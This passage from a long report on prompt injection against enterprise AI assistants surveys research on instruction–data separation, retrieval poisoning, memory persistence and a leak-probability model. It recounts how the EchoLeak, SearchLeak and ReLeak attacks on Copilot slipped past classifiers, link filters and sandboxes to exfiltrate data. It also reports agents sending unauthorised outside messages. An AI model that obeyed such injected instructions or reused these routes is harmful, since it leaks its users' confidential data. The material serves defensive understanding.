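| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

*Results from Rahman and Kim, with 10 to 20 single attempts for each version of an attack.*

All six models are small or old. Four have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current product would leak. The more lasting finding is that a model can score perfectly against crude attacks and still do very poorly when an attack seeks the same leak in different words.

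The researchers also removed the confidentiality rule to measure its effect. GPT-4o still ignored every crude injection, and its leaks under reframing rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. Identical runs could differ by about 13 points, so the rule may have made no difference. A broader rule that forbade passing on the secret "in any form" stopped the leaks in all 120 attempts. But when Rahman and Kim dropped that phrase and listed only specific forbidden actions, 48.8% of attempts succeeded, and an employer could easily mistake this weaker rule for the stronger one.

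Rahman and Kim conclude that the agent followed a step that looked like part of its task, rather than being talked out of a refusal. This fits the account of role confusion only loosely, because these requests didn't particularly imitate the user, and the researchers couldn't probe GPT-4o's internal states. Models may mistake data for instructions in more than one way.

The effect also depended heavily on how the page was written. Five paraphrases of one successful attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 52%. At those rates, an attacker who tried three such wordings would have about a 96% chance of at least one success, but only by starting with a page already known to work. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around new pretexts, all 130 attempts failed.

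The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with the reframed pages, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. They tested only whether the secret would appear in its reply, and they didn't connect it to other systems. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more successful attack from 2025, in which outside researchers wrote an email that passed off the theft of employee data as routine HR work. The email worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests in which the user asked for thorough research on that day's email about new employees.

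### The argument that nobody can fully remove the flaw

Several writers have concluded that prompt injection is permanent. Put as a series of steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One channel carries both instructions and data.
2. No rule inside the model separates them with certainty.
3. An attacker can keep trying new wordings.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the model will never obey an instruction hidden in data.

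Pant and colleagues give the most formal version of the argument. They require a model to make the same decisions about refusing, using tools and saving memories for any two pieces of untrusted text that mean the same thing, regardless of wording or encoding. They argue that no training can guarantee this in a standard model.

Instructions and data clearly reach the model through the same channel. A standard model computes its output from a weighted mixture of the preceding tokens, and it could not summarise an email if the email's tokens had no weight.

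The claim about separation rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal state for a piece of text and must guess whether the text is trusted, with both answers equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of states are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap.

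Pant and colleagues prove that bare embeddings overlap, since a word has the same embedding in an instruction as in an email. This shows little, because the model processes each word together with everything before it. They only assume that the resulting internal states also overlap. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this, but they compare system prompts with chat messages, which differ in topic as well as in who wrote them. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, because they kept the text constant and changed the markers. If nobody has forged a marker, the sequence does contain information about where each piece of text came from. The trained models tested so far don't use that information reliably, but other models might.

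Developers can train and test a model on only a finite number of phrasings, but a request can be phrased in unlimited ways, so some phrasings always remain untested. Persistence also helps attackers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may reject every variation on a bad idea, but attackers also learn from their failures.

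*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. The email assistant tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in *The Framing Gap*. The user asked it only to read mail, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message anyway. Ready-made emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the attack emails. It could see the assistant's system prompt and revised the emails after each failure, in three runs of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. This attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

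The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of that rise came from writing for a known target rather than from repeated attempts. The assistant had recognised a ready-made email as prompt injection, but it accepted a message forged to look like an earlier one from the user as permission. The test counted all unauthorised messages, including those that contained nothing secret.

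Together, the steps support the claim that testing and training cannot certify a model as safe against every wording, but they do not show that every model must fail. Pant and colleagues blur this distinction at the end of their proof, where they treat a wording that nobody has checked as one on which the model fails. Their requirement is also narrower than resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every hidden order, however phrased, would satisfy it. Schneier and Raghavan waver similarly, first calling prompt injection unsolvable and then writing, more defensibly, that they don't know whether a model with a single channel could be made immune.

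The weaker conclusion is still worrying for a company that must keep an acquisition contract confidential, because the outsider chooses the wording of the hidden instructions after the developer has finished testing.

### Models that mark data apart

A model that receives instructions and data through the same channel can still treat their tokens differently. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the first step of the model's computation. Tokens in instructions keep their usual embeddings, but when the surrounding software identifies a token as data, the model rotates its embedding by 90 degrees. The model therefore initially represents "send" in the employer's rules and "send" in the outsider's email with different lists of numbers. The outsider can't write anything that undoes the rotation, because it depends on where the text came from.

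The researchers applied this method to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. Each model was scored on following the instruction in the first case and ignoring it in the second. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models using text markers. In single-turn tests, the average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

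In a further experiment, they restored the usual embeddings of a hidden instruction's tokens and changed nothing else. The model followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation for Ye and colleagues' argument that a model's internal labelling of text affects whether it obeys.

Pant and colleagues accept that ASIDE falls outside their theorem, because an attacker cannot forge its label. But the results suggest that part of their argument still applies, because the model must still learn from a finite number of examples what to do with the label. In an ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, yet more than 40% of the injections in two of the test sets still worked.

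Shilov, Yang and colleagues (*Heads of Security*, 2026) intervene at a later step. A model contains many attention heads, components that set how much weight each earlier token gets. The researchers let every head learn one factor between 0 and 1 for trusted text and another for untrusted text. If a head would normally weight the analyst's request and the outsider's email equally, factors of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email give the request about 91% of the weight. Other heads can keep giving the email a lot of weight, so the model can still summarise it.

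They tested this on gpt-oss-20b with attacks written by another model that had practised on real targets. The most successful attacker had a 97% success rate against the original model and 10% against the modified one. An attacker with access to the model's internals could still reach 50%, using about three times as much compute. ASIDE did badly in the same comparison because it left gpt-oss-20b largely unable to call tools, which enterprise agents need to do. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so the comparison was probably fair to it.

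Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can adapt to any published defence and that no finite set of tests can establish security. They also limit their method to content the model should treat purely as data, whereas someone who asks an agent to install a program may well want it to follow the instructions on the program's web page.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take that limitation further. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement is data, and the agent may need to act on it. If the agent can't check the approval, a true claim and a false one look identical, so it must act with the same probability, p, in both cases. It pays a fraudster with probability p and turns away an honest traveller with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, however well the model separates instructions from data. The proof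 does not show that agents will always face true and false claims that look identical, since that depends on what they can verify.

Agents can make some of these mistakes without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents in 100 scenarios where a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. The agent's principal had not approved the outside message. GPT-5.2 sent it in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear authorisation can evidently remove much of the ambiguity.

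### People are deceived too

One objection accepts the argument's steps but disputes their importance, because companies already trust employees with secrets without a guarantee that they will never fall for a trick. OpenAI makes a version of this objection. According to Fortune (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Its later guidance compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and limits how much each worker can refund. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person, though it says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

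The Decoder calls it misleading to compare prompt injection to scams, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the model's architecture. The causes do differ, but a company losing a contract would care more about how often each kind of deception works and how much it costs.

Schneier and Raghavan note that a restaurant worker who gets a strange request for the contents of the till can stop and ask the manager, whereas a language model tends to decide without asking. People also weigh who is asking and what is normal in the job. These defences can fail too, and they describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But pausing to check resolves the travel-refund problem, because a clerk who doubts the approval can ring the head of department. A company could have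 its agent make a similar check.

Scale is harder to fix, because thousands of companies can run the same model, whereas a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. Tricks can also work on different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on GPT-5.4, where they succeeded 63.3% of the time, and on Gemini 3 Pro, where they succeeded 92.6% of the time. An attacker who finds one effective email may be able to use it many times before anyone notices.

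### A safe system around an unreliable model

The argument concerns what a model can guarantee, but the product a company buys can include safeguards outside the model. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude designs in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement. For example, if separate software blocked every message from the analyst's assistant to an address outside the company, the message containing the contract wouldn't leave even if the assistant fully obeyed the outsider's email.

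Such a guarantee covers only the actions that the software checks. The same assistant could still obey a hidden instruction to give the analyst a false summary of the week's mail, and the software would not block it.

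## What must hold together for a leak to happen

An assistant can obey the outsider's email completely and still leak nothing if it can't send messages, load anything from the internet or write anywhere the outsider can read. The acquisition contract then appears only on the analyst's screen.

Willison's rule of thumb, published in June 2025, is that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an external channel that could carry the data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant with access to a work mailbox has the first two almost by definition, because the mailbox holds both company secrets and messages from strangers.

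Past fixes support this idea. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of theft had worked since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. The models presumably still followed some hidden instructions, but they could no longer send the stolen data out.

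A company that combines tools itself can't count on such repairs, since no single vendor controls the whole system. MCP makes tools easy to combine, and sometimes a single server provides all the abilities a leak requires. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read private code, read reports that anyone can file on a public software project, and publish changes where the person who filed the report could see them.

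### The hostile text has to be retrieved

The trifecta also implicitly requires that retrieval pick the hostile email, which otherwise has no effect. A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and for most questions retrieval picks only a few.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier experiments for mostly skipping the retrieval step. Some put the hostile text straight into the model's context, and others had the simulated user ask about the latest email, which was the hostile one.

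The researchers studied a common form of retrieval. An embedding model turns the user's question and each document into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match the question's. In these tests, the software passed the top five documents to the language model. The researchers chose 100 questions from each of 11 public search collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one hostile text for each question.

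Ordinary hostile text never reached the top five in any collection. The researchers used an automated search to find a short string of words and word fragments that made the text match a particular question. With this string added, the hostile text reached the top five nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. Results were similar across eight embedding models, some of them commercial, and preparing the text cost as little as $0.21 per question.

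The size of the collection made no noticeable difference. Competition from genuine documents mattered more, so an attack is harder when the company's own files answer the question well.

Chang and colleagues also tested whole email assistants, using an Enron employee's mail, which became public after the energy company collapsed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions based on the mail, such as how the company confirmed deals with brokers. The researchers planted one hostile email per question and ran everything five times. In one design a single agent had all the tools, and in another a team of agents divided the work.

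| Attacker's goal | Hostile email retrieved | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a set answer | 100% | 16% |
| Get a phishing link into an email the agent sends | 100% | 84% |
| Email a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 98% |
| Run code that steals login keys (single agent) | 100% | 2% |
| Run code that steals login keys (team of agents) | 100% | 80% |

*Results from Chang and colleagues for GPT-4o, with the version of the attack that worked best overall.*

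Retrieval almost always found the hostile email, but the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the email's instructions and how the agents were organised. The researchers suggest that the team of agents protected the login keys so poorly because the agent that ran the code received only another agent's request. Without the email or the user's question, it had little reason to treat the code as suspicious.

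GPT-4o is an old model, so the right-hand column is weak evidence about current ones. The retrieval figures may stay relevant for longer because they depend mainly on the embedding model. However, the attacker must guess roughly what the user will ask, and it helps a lot to know which embedding model the product uses. Text prepared with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Some products also combine this kind of search with keyword matching, or have a second model reorder the results. The researchers tested neither and accept that either might weaken the attack.

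For some requests, retrieval is hardly an obstacle. If the analyst asks for a summary of this week's mail, the assistant selects messages by date, and the outsider only has to send one during the week. People do ask assistants what has just come in, so tests built on the latest email reflect a real use. Chang and colleagues regard such tests as idealised, which is fair if the aim is to test search.

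### The chance of a leak from one request

Four conditions have to hold in the same request:

- R: retrieval puts the hostile text in the context.
- O: the model obeys it.
- S: a secret the attacker wants is within the tool's reach.
- C: an exfiltration channel is open, so the secret can get to a place the attacker can read.

The chance of a leak is then

P(leak) = P(R) × P(O | R) × P(S | R, O) × P(C | R, O, S)

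where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the ordinary rule for the probability of several things all happening, so the formula itself is not in doubt. Finding the right numbers for a real product is much harder.

Suppose, using invented values, that retrieval picks up the outsider's email in 30% of the analyst's requests, and the model follows the email's instructions in 5% of those. The model can access a secret in half of those cases, and when it can, a channel for sending the secret out is open 20% of the time.

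0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0015

That is about one request in 670, which sounds tolerable. But a department could easily make 1,000 requests, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. Suppose the vendor retrains the model and halves obedience to 2.5%. The expected number of leaks also halves, from 1.5 to 0.75, but the chance of at least one only falls to about 53%. Getting it below 5% would take an obedience rate of about 0.17%, roughly a thirtieth of the starting value.

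Closing every channel reduces the chance of a leak to zero, whatever the other three factors are. Setting any other factor to zero would do the same, but nobody can promise a model that never obeys hidden instructions. An assistant that never sees outside mail, or never reaches anything confidential, wouldn't do the job the company bought it for. The channel is therefore the most promising factor to eliminate, although Willison warns that the possible routes are "almost limitless" and include loading an image or offering the user a link.

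Each probability also applies only under the conditions after its bar. In the Enron tests, the chance of stealing the login keys once the email had been retrieved was 2% with one agent and 80% with a team of agents. Using the single-agent rate for the team would underestimate this chance by a factor of 40.

In a jailbreak, R and C are both 1, because an employee who wants colleagues' salaries from an HR bot types straight into its context and reads the answer on the screen. With the same invented values, each attempt would succeed 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.5). Limiting what the bot can read would reduce this risk, but blocking messages to outside addresses would not.

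### Real requests are not independent

The 78% figure is based on the assumption that each request is independent of the others. But one hostile email can stay in a mailbox for months, and the same model reads the same words each time the system retrieves it.

In the extreme case, obedience depends entirely on the email. If the model always obeys 5% of hostile emails and never obeys the other 95%, the average chance of a leak per request is still 0.0015. But with one hostile email in the mailbox, the chance of any leak over 1,000 requests is only about 5%, and an email that does work causes about 30 leaks. The expected number of leaks is 1.5 in both versions, but here a mailbox will probably have either none or about 30.

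The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a model can respond differently to the same text each time. The attacker can also send more than one email. If 20 differently worded messages each have an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Channels tend to open and close for everyone at once. When an administrator adds a connector, every employee's assistant gains a new way to send data outside the company, until a vendor ships a fix that removes it. Access to secrets is uneven. People working on an acquisition can read the contract, but most of their colleagues can't, so a company-wide average would hide the few accounts where a leak would do the most damage.

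So the formula is more useful for comparing changes than for forecasting. A company can use it to see that halving one factor halves the expected number of leaks, even without a good estimate of that number.

### Attacks described in stages

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages from the first entry to the final damage. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to prompt injection, which they think has developed into a form of malware they call "promptware". Their chain has seven stages, most of which correspond at least loosely to part of the formula.

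| Stage | What happens | Effect on the chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | This is condition R |
| Privilege escalation | Jailbreaking overcomes a refusal | Raises O |
| Reconnaissance | The hostile text has the model look for useful data and tools | Helps find a secret and a channel |
| Persistence | The instruction survives for later use | Raises R in later requests |
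| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Lets the attacker try again |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents or users | Exposes more requests |
| Actions on objective | Data leave, or some other harm follows | Needs S and C if the aim is theft |

An attack doesn't need every stage. Attackers can skip reconnaissance if they already know the product, and they can skip jailbreaking if the model would follow the hidden instruction without it. Persistence, command and control, and lateral movement can make an attack worse, but the outsider can steal the analyst's contract without any of them.

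Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the attack stages they involved. None involved more than five stages. The paper's table lists 22 with at least four (at least 21, according to the abstract): none of the three from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 since. The researchers see a trend towards longer attacks. They may be right, but they chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and three cases are a small baseline for 2023.

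The 14 shorter cases deserve as much attention from a company worried about its files. In one, from January 2026, an attack used an uploaded document to extract HR data through Notion's AI assistant in three stages. Clearing the assistant's memory or stopping the attack from spreading would not have prevented that theft.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release added techniques that target or use AI. ATT&CK lists indirect prompt injection and AI-enabled exfiltration separately. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) explains that this is useful because injection breaches the boundary between instructions and data, while exfiltration depends on what the assistant and the services around it can do with the data. A classifier that looks for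 hostile text can't enforce a network rule. In the Copilot attacks that Tamilselvan describes, hostile emails led to leaks by three routes. The researchers who found the attacks knew of no affected customers.

Separating injection from exfiltration also accounts for leaks that start in other ways. ATLAS, MITRE's sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems, includes *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which covers data sent out inside an apparently legitimate action, such as an email or an update to a customer record. Prompt injection can trigger that action, but the tool itself may also be malicious, in which case a company could filter every incoming email perfectly and still lose the data. Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, lists gathering data from a retrieval database and sending the data out as separate steps, and notes that such a database can include most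 of an organisation's internal documents.

### When memory carries the instruction forward

Memory is a hard case for the trifecta because the three ingredients need not be present in the same session.

Suppose the analyst's company runs its assistant in two modes. One can browse the web but can't open work files. The other can open work files and send messages but reads nothing from outside. Each mode looks safe because it lacks part of the trifecta, but the two share a memory.

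On Monday the analyst uses the first mode to summarise a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page gets the assistant to save an instruction as one of the analyst's preferences. No confidential data are involved, and nothing leaves the company. On Thursday the analyst opens the contract in the second mode. The context now holds the analyst's question, the contract and the saved "preference", which tells the assistant to send a copy of any contract to an outside address.

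The trifecta still applies here, but only if the company applies it to everything that shares the memory. The saved note is still untrusted content on Thursday, even though it is stored with the analyst's own preferences. Checking each mode separately would miss this, as would a filter that checks only incoming emails and web pages.

Researchers have demonstrated both the basic attack and a more elaborate version. Brodt and colleagues include a September 2024 case in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT kept leaking data in later conversations. In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on an agent called OpenClaw, according to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems. A web page got the agent to run a script that placed the attacker's instructions in the agent's future system prompts, the part of the context that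 developers train models to trust most.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. A retrieval-dependent instruction stays in an email or document until retrieval happens to pick it up again, while a retrieval-independent one enters a memory that the product loads into every conversation. Nine of their 36 cases were retrieval-dependent and six were retrieval-independent. Anyone who can send an email to a mailbox can already plant a retrieval-dependent instruction there.

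With the second kind, P(R) becomes 1. In the invented example, this more than triples the chance of a leak per request, from 0.0015 to 0.005. The researchers write that this kind of persistence guarantees reactivation. It does guarantee that the text will be there, but the model may still ignore it.

The attack also requires the model to first obey the instruction to save something. If there is a 1% chance that it obeys, the chance of a later leak through that memory can't exceed 1%, however many requests follow. Refusing to save anything from outside text would therefore stop the attack before those requests begin.

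Memory also lets an attacker plant an instruction before the secret exists. A note saved in March can affect how the tool handles a contract that arrives in June, and the note doesn't have to specify what to steal. In an October 2024 demonstration, a saved memory made ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker controlled. Brodt and colleagues found only one other case of such remote control in their collection, and there it lasted only for a session.

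An investigator examining the June conversation might find no hostile email or web page in it. The text that caused the leak would have arrived three months earlier, possibly in a chat the analyst had since deleted. With the preview version of Copilot's memory, the audit log would not help either.

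## The ways data get out

If an analyst's AI assistant obeys instructions in an outsider's email, it can leak a confidential acquisition contract through any exfiltration channel left open. Closing every channel is hard because most of them are features that customers want, such as images in answers or spreadsheets generated on request.

Many of these channels work because loading something from the web also sends data out. To load a page or a picture, a computer sends the address of that page or picture to a server, which usually logs it. The address can also carry extra text, such as the search term in the address of a search results page. If software inside the company requests an address on an attacker's website with the contract price written into it, the price appears in the attacker's log, even if the site sends nothing back.

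### Why the channels exist

The best-known channel is the formatting of the answer. Models often write answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables, links and pictures, which the employee's browser turns into a formatted page. The browser loads a picture as soon as it displays the answer, so an attacker who gets the model to include one doesn't need anybody to click on it, as they would with a link.

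Many assistants can also open web pages, for example to find today's news about a competitor. The request usually comes from the vendor's servers, so the employee's browser settings don't apply. Although opening a page is a "read" action, it can send data out as well as a message could, because the data can be included in the page's address.

An assistant that drafts a report may save it as a file, which can contain links and pictures. Before anyone opens the file, other software, such as a storage service, might make a preview, index the text or check the links, and some of these steps can involve a request to an outside address.

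Some assistants run code, because a program can add up a large spreadsheet more reliably than a language model can. The model writes a short program, and the product runs it in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the program from everything else. The sandbox has to block network connections, because otherwise the program could send data out.

An assistant may also leak data through connectors that let it update a shared document, reply to a customer or post on a project page, if people outside the company can read what it writes. In Willison's GitHub example, the data got out in a change published on a public software project. Zenity's customer-service agent sent it in a reply to the attacker's email. A list of approved websites does little to prevent such leaks, because the company has already approved the service that carries the data.

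The last channel is the user. An assistant that can't send data out can still show the user a false message, and the user may then type a password into the attacker's website.

Security companies found all the flaws described below, and such findings help promote the products or services they sell. Their demonstrations show that an attack was possible, but the companies generally give no success rate. Microsoft fixed the flaws found in its products, which provides some confirmation of those findings.

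### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the first of the three Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to a repost on techwormom.pages.dev. Aim published the details on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

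The EchoLeak attack began with an email that anyone outside the company could send. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past several safeguards.

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier meant to detect prompt injections in incoming content and keep them from reaching the model. It missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to a human recipient.

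Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so they wrote a long message covering many workplace topics, hoping some part would match whatever the employee asked. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often. Chang and colleagues later found that ordinary hostile text never reached the top five results in their tests, so the email's breadth may have mattered a good deal.

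Once the email was in the context, the instructions in it directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise every link format. The researchers used this gap to produce first a link that the employee would have to click, and then an image that the browser would request automatically.

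The browser had its own safeguard, a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites a page may load content from. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of those would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one such service in SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation first. Another, in Microsoft Teams, had no such requirement. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the secret.

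Copilot normally cites the messages it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the hostile email also got it to leave out that citation.

The attack could take anything in the context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail and files, but not everything the employee could open. The acquisition contract could have leaked only if Copilot had brought it into the same conversation as the email.

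Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind on a widely used AI product. According to Ravia, earlier attacks needed the user to point a chatbot at a hostile page, or limited what the attacker could take. Willison (2025), in a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's post, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, regards EchoLeak as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already shown in other products. These judgments are compatible, because putting a secret in a web address was an old idea, but doing it through an unopened email and past several working safeguards was new.

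### LLM scope violation

Aim's researchers thought "prompt injection" was too broad a term for EchoLeak, so they proposed "LLM scope violation" for the narrower case in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company determined what the model did with the company's internal data.

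Ravia is in effect describing a confused deputy, but hopes that a new, narrower term will help people develop specific defences for language models. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, but naming one type, the stack overflow, helped them develop a specific defence, a marker value that reveals when data has spilled over its boundary.

Checking for scope violations improves on what Microsoft's classifier was looking for. A classifier that looks for instructions to an AI in an email will struggle when the same sentence could be meant for a person. A check for scope violations would test whether external text controls what happens to internal data, and the result wouldn't depend on whom the email seems to address.

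However, a legitimate email can also meet the first half of the definition. If a supplier asks which of its invoices are unpaid and the analyst tells the assistant to draft a reply, the supplier's email rightly leads the model to look in the company's accounts. The analyst's consent probably covers the unpaid invoices but not the acquisition contract, and software would need some way to detect that limit.

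Ravia's post ends by recommending a guardrail that Aim developed against scope violations, so Aim had a commercial reason to present them as a distinct threat that existing products missed. The post gives no test results for the guardrail.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the data-security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot. It published its account, *SearchLeak* (2026), on 15 June, and TechRadar reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw earlier that month. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026), a version republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, does not give the date the flaw was first reported to Microsoft.

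This attack needed only one click on a link that opened Copilot's enterprise search page with a question already filled in. Copilot treated the question as instructions and began searching the victim's mailbox. As in the earlier example, the prompt was in the link, so a filter on retrieved email would not catch it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that phishing protection might also miss the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain.

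The instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of a picture. To guard against dangerous formatting, Microsoft's software wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any such formatting as plain text and load nothing. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the browser requested the picture before the software wrapped the answer. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two steps happens first.

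The browser's list of permitted sites still blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can analyse a picture at an address the user supplies. Bing fetched the picture from the attacker's server, and the request included the email title. In the example, the title contained a sign-in code, so even a title could be valuable. Taler adds that the same method could reach meeting details and files, since Copilot searched with all the victim's permissions.

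The attack needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot had not treated the question as instructions, the attacker could not have put a picture in the answer. If the answer had been wrapped earlier, the browser would not have requested the picture. The browser would also have blocked a direct request to the attacker's site, so the attack relied on Bing's servers to fetch from it. The attacker used the model to reach these last two weaknesses, which were familiar web flaws. Server-side fetching like Bing's has caused trouble for over a decade.

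Taler recommends making the output safe when the browser displays it, and treating any permitted site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible channel for leaks. The second recommendation would have been useful a year earlier, since the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing and the Teams service that EchoLeak used.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team disclosed three more attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a follow-up to EchoLeak. Cato sells several AI security products, including some for agents.

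Each attack again started with an outside email that the employee didn't have to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, followed the instructions in it and used the employee's permissions to look up confidential information. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak, but that its injection classifier failed to stop any of the three attacks. They differed in how they sent the data out.

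| What Copilot produced | What contacted the attacker's server | When | Repaired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer containing a picture | A Microsoft service, Bing | When the browser loaded the picture | 15 November |
| A file containing a link | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | One to eight minutes after the conversation | 11 November |
| A program | The program itself | While the program ran | 17 September |

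*Repair dates from Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August.*

The picture attack resembled SearchLeak but didn't need a click. The browser's policy controlled where pictures could load from, but not what Bing did with the request. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in early June, but the fix evidently didn't cover every way of using Bing as a go-between. Cato had direct evidence that data got out because its own server logged confidential information from an internal email.

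In the file attack, Copilot created a document containing a link with the secret in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Something then requested that address, although nobody had opened the document or clicked the link. Tamilselvan reports that Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and that the timing and technical details of the requests were consistent with automated link inspection. If link inspection was the cause, a safety step that many services include may have sent the data out. Because of the delay, the employee could have closed the chat before the leak happened. The request also came from Microsoft's servers, so the company's own network monitoring would probably have missed it.

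The code attack was the simplest. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs, allows no network traffic in or out, but Cato's program sent data straight to an outside server. Tamilselvan explains that settings inside a sandbox can influence how a program connects but cannot replace a block in the network itself. The interpreter is also available to agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

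Cato's researchers found these weaknesses by directing AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a similar adaptive attacker, but Cato's targeted a commercial product. Such agents probably make it easier for attackers, as well as security companies, to search for new channels.

Other researchers broke out of Copilot's sandbox at about the same time. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), which the security company Rubrik published on 6 August, describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The document opened a live connection to the attacker, who could then send prompts to the user's session, read the answers and decide what to ask next. The attacker therefore didn't need to guess beforehand which secrets the user had. Rubrik calls this the first documented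 case of "remote prompt execution". The October 2024 demonstration in which ChatGPT kept fetching new instructions was an obvious forerunner, although Rubrik's term also requires that the attacker can read the replies.

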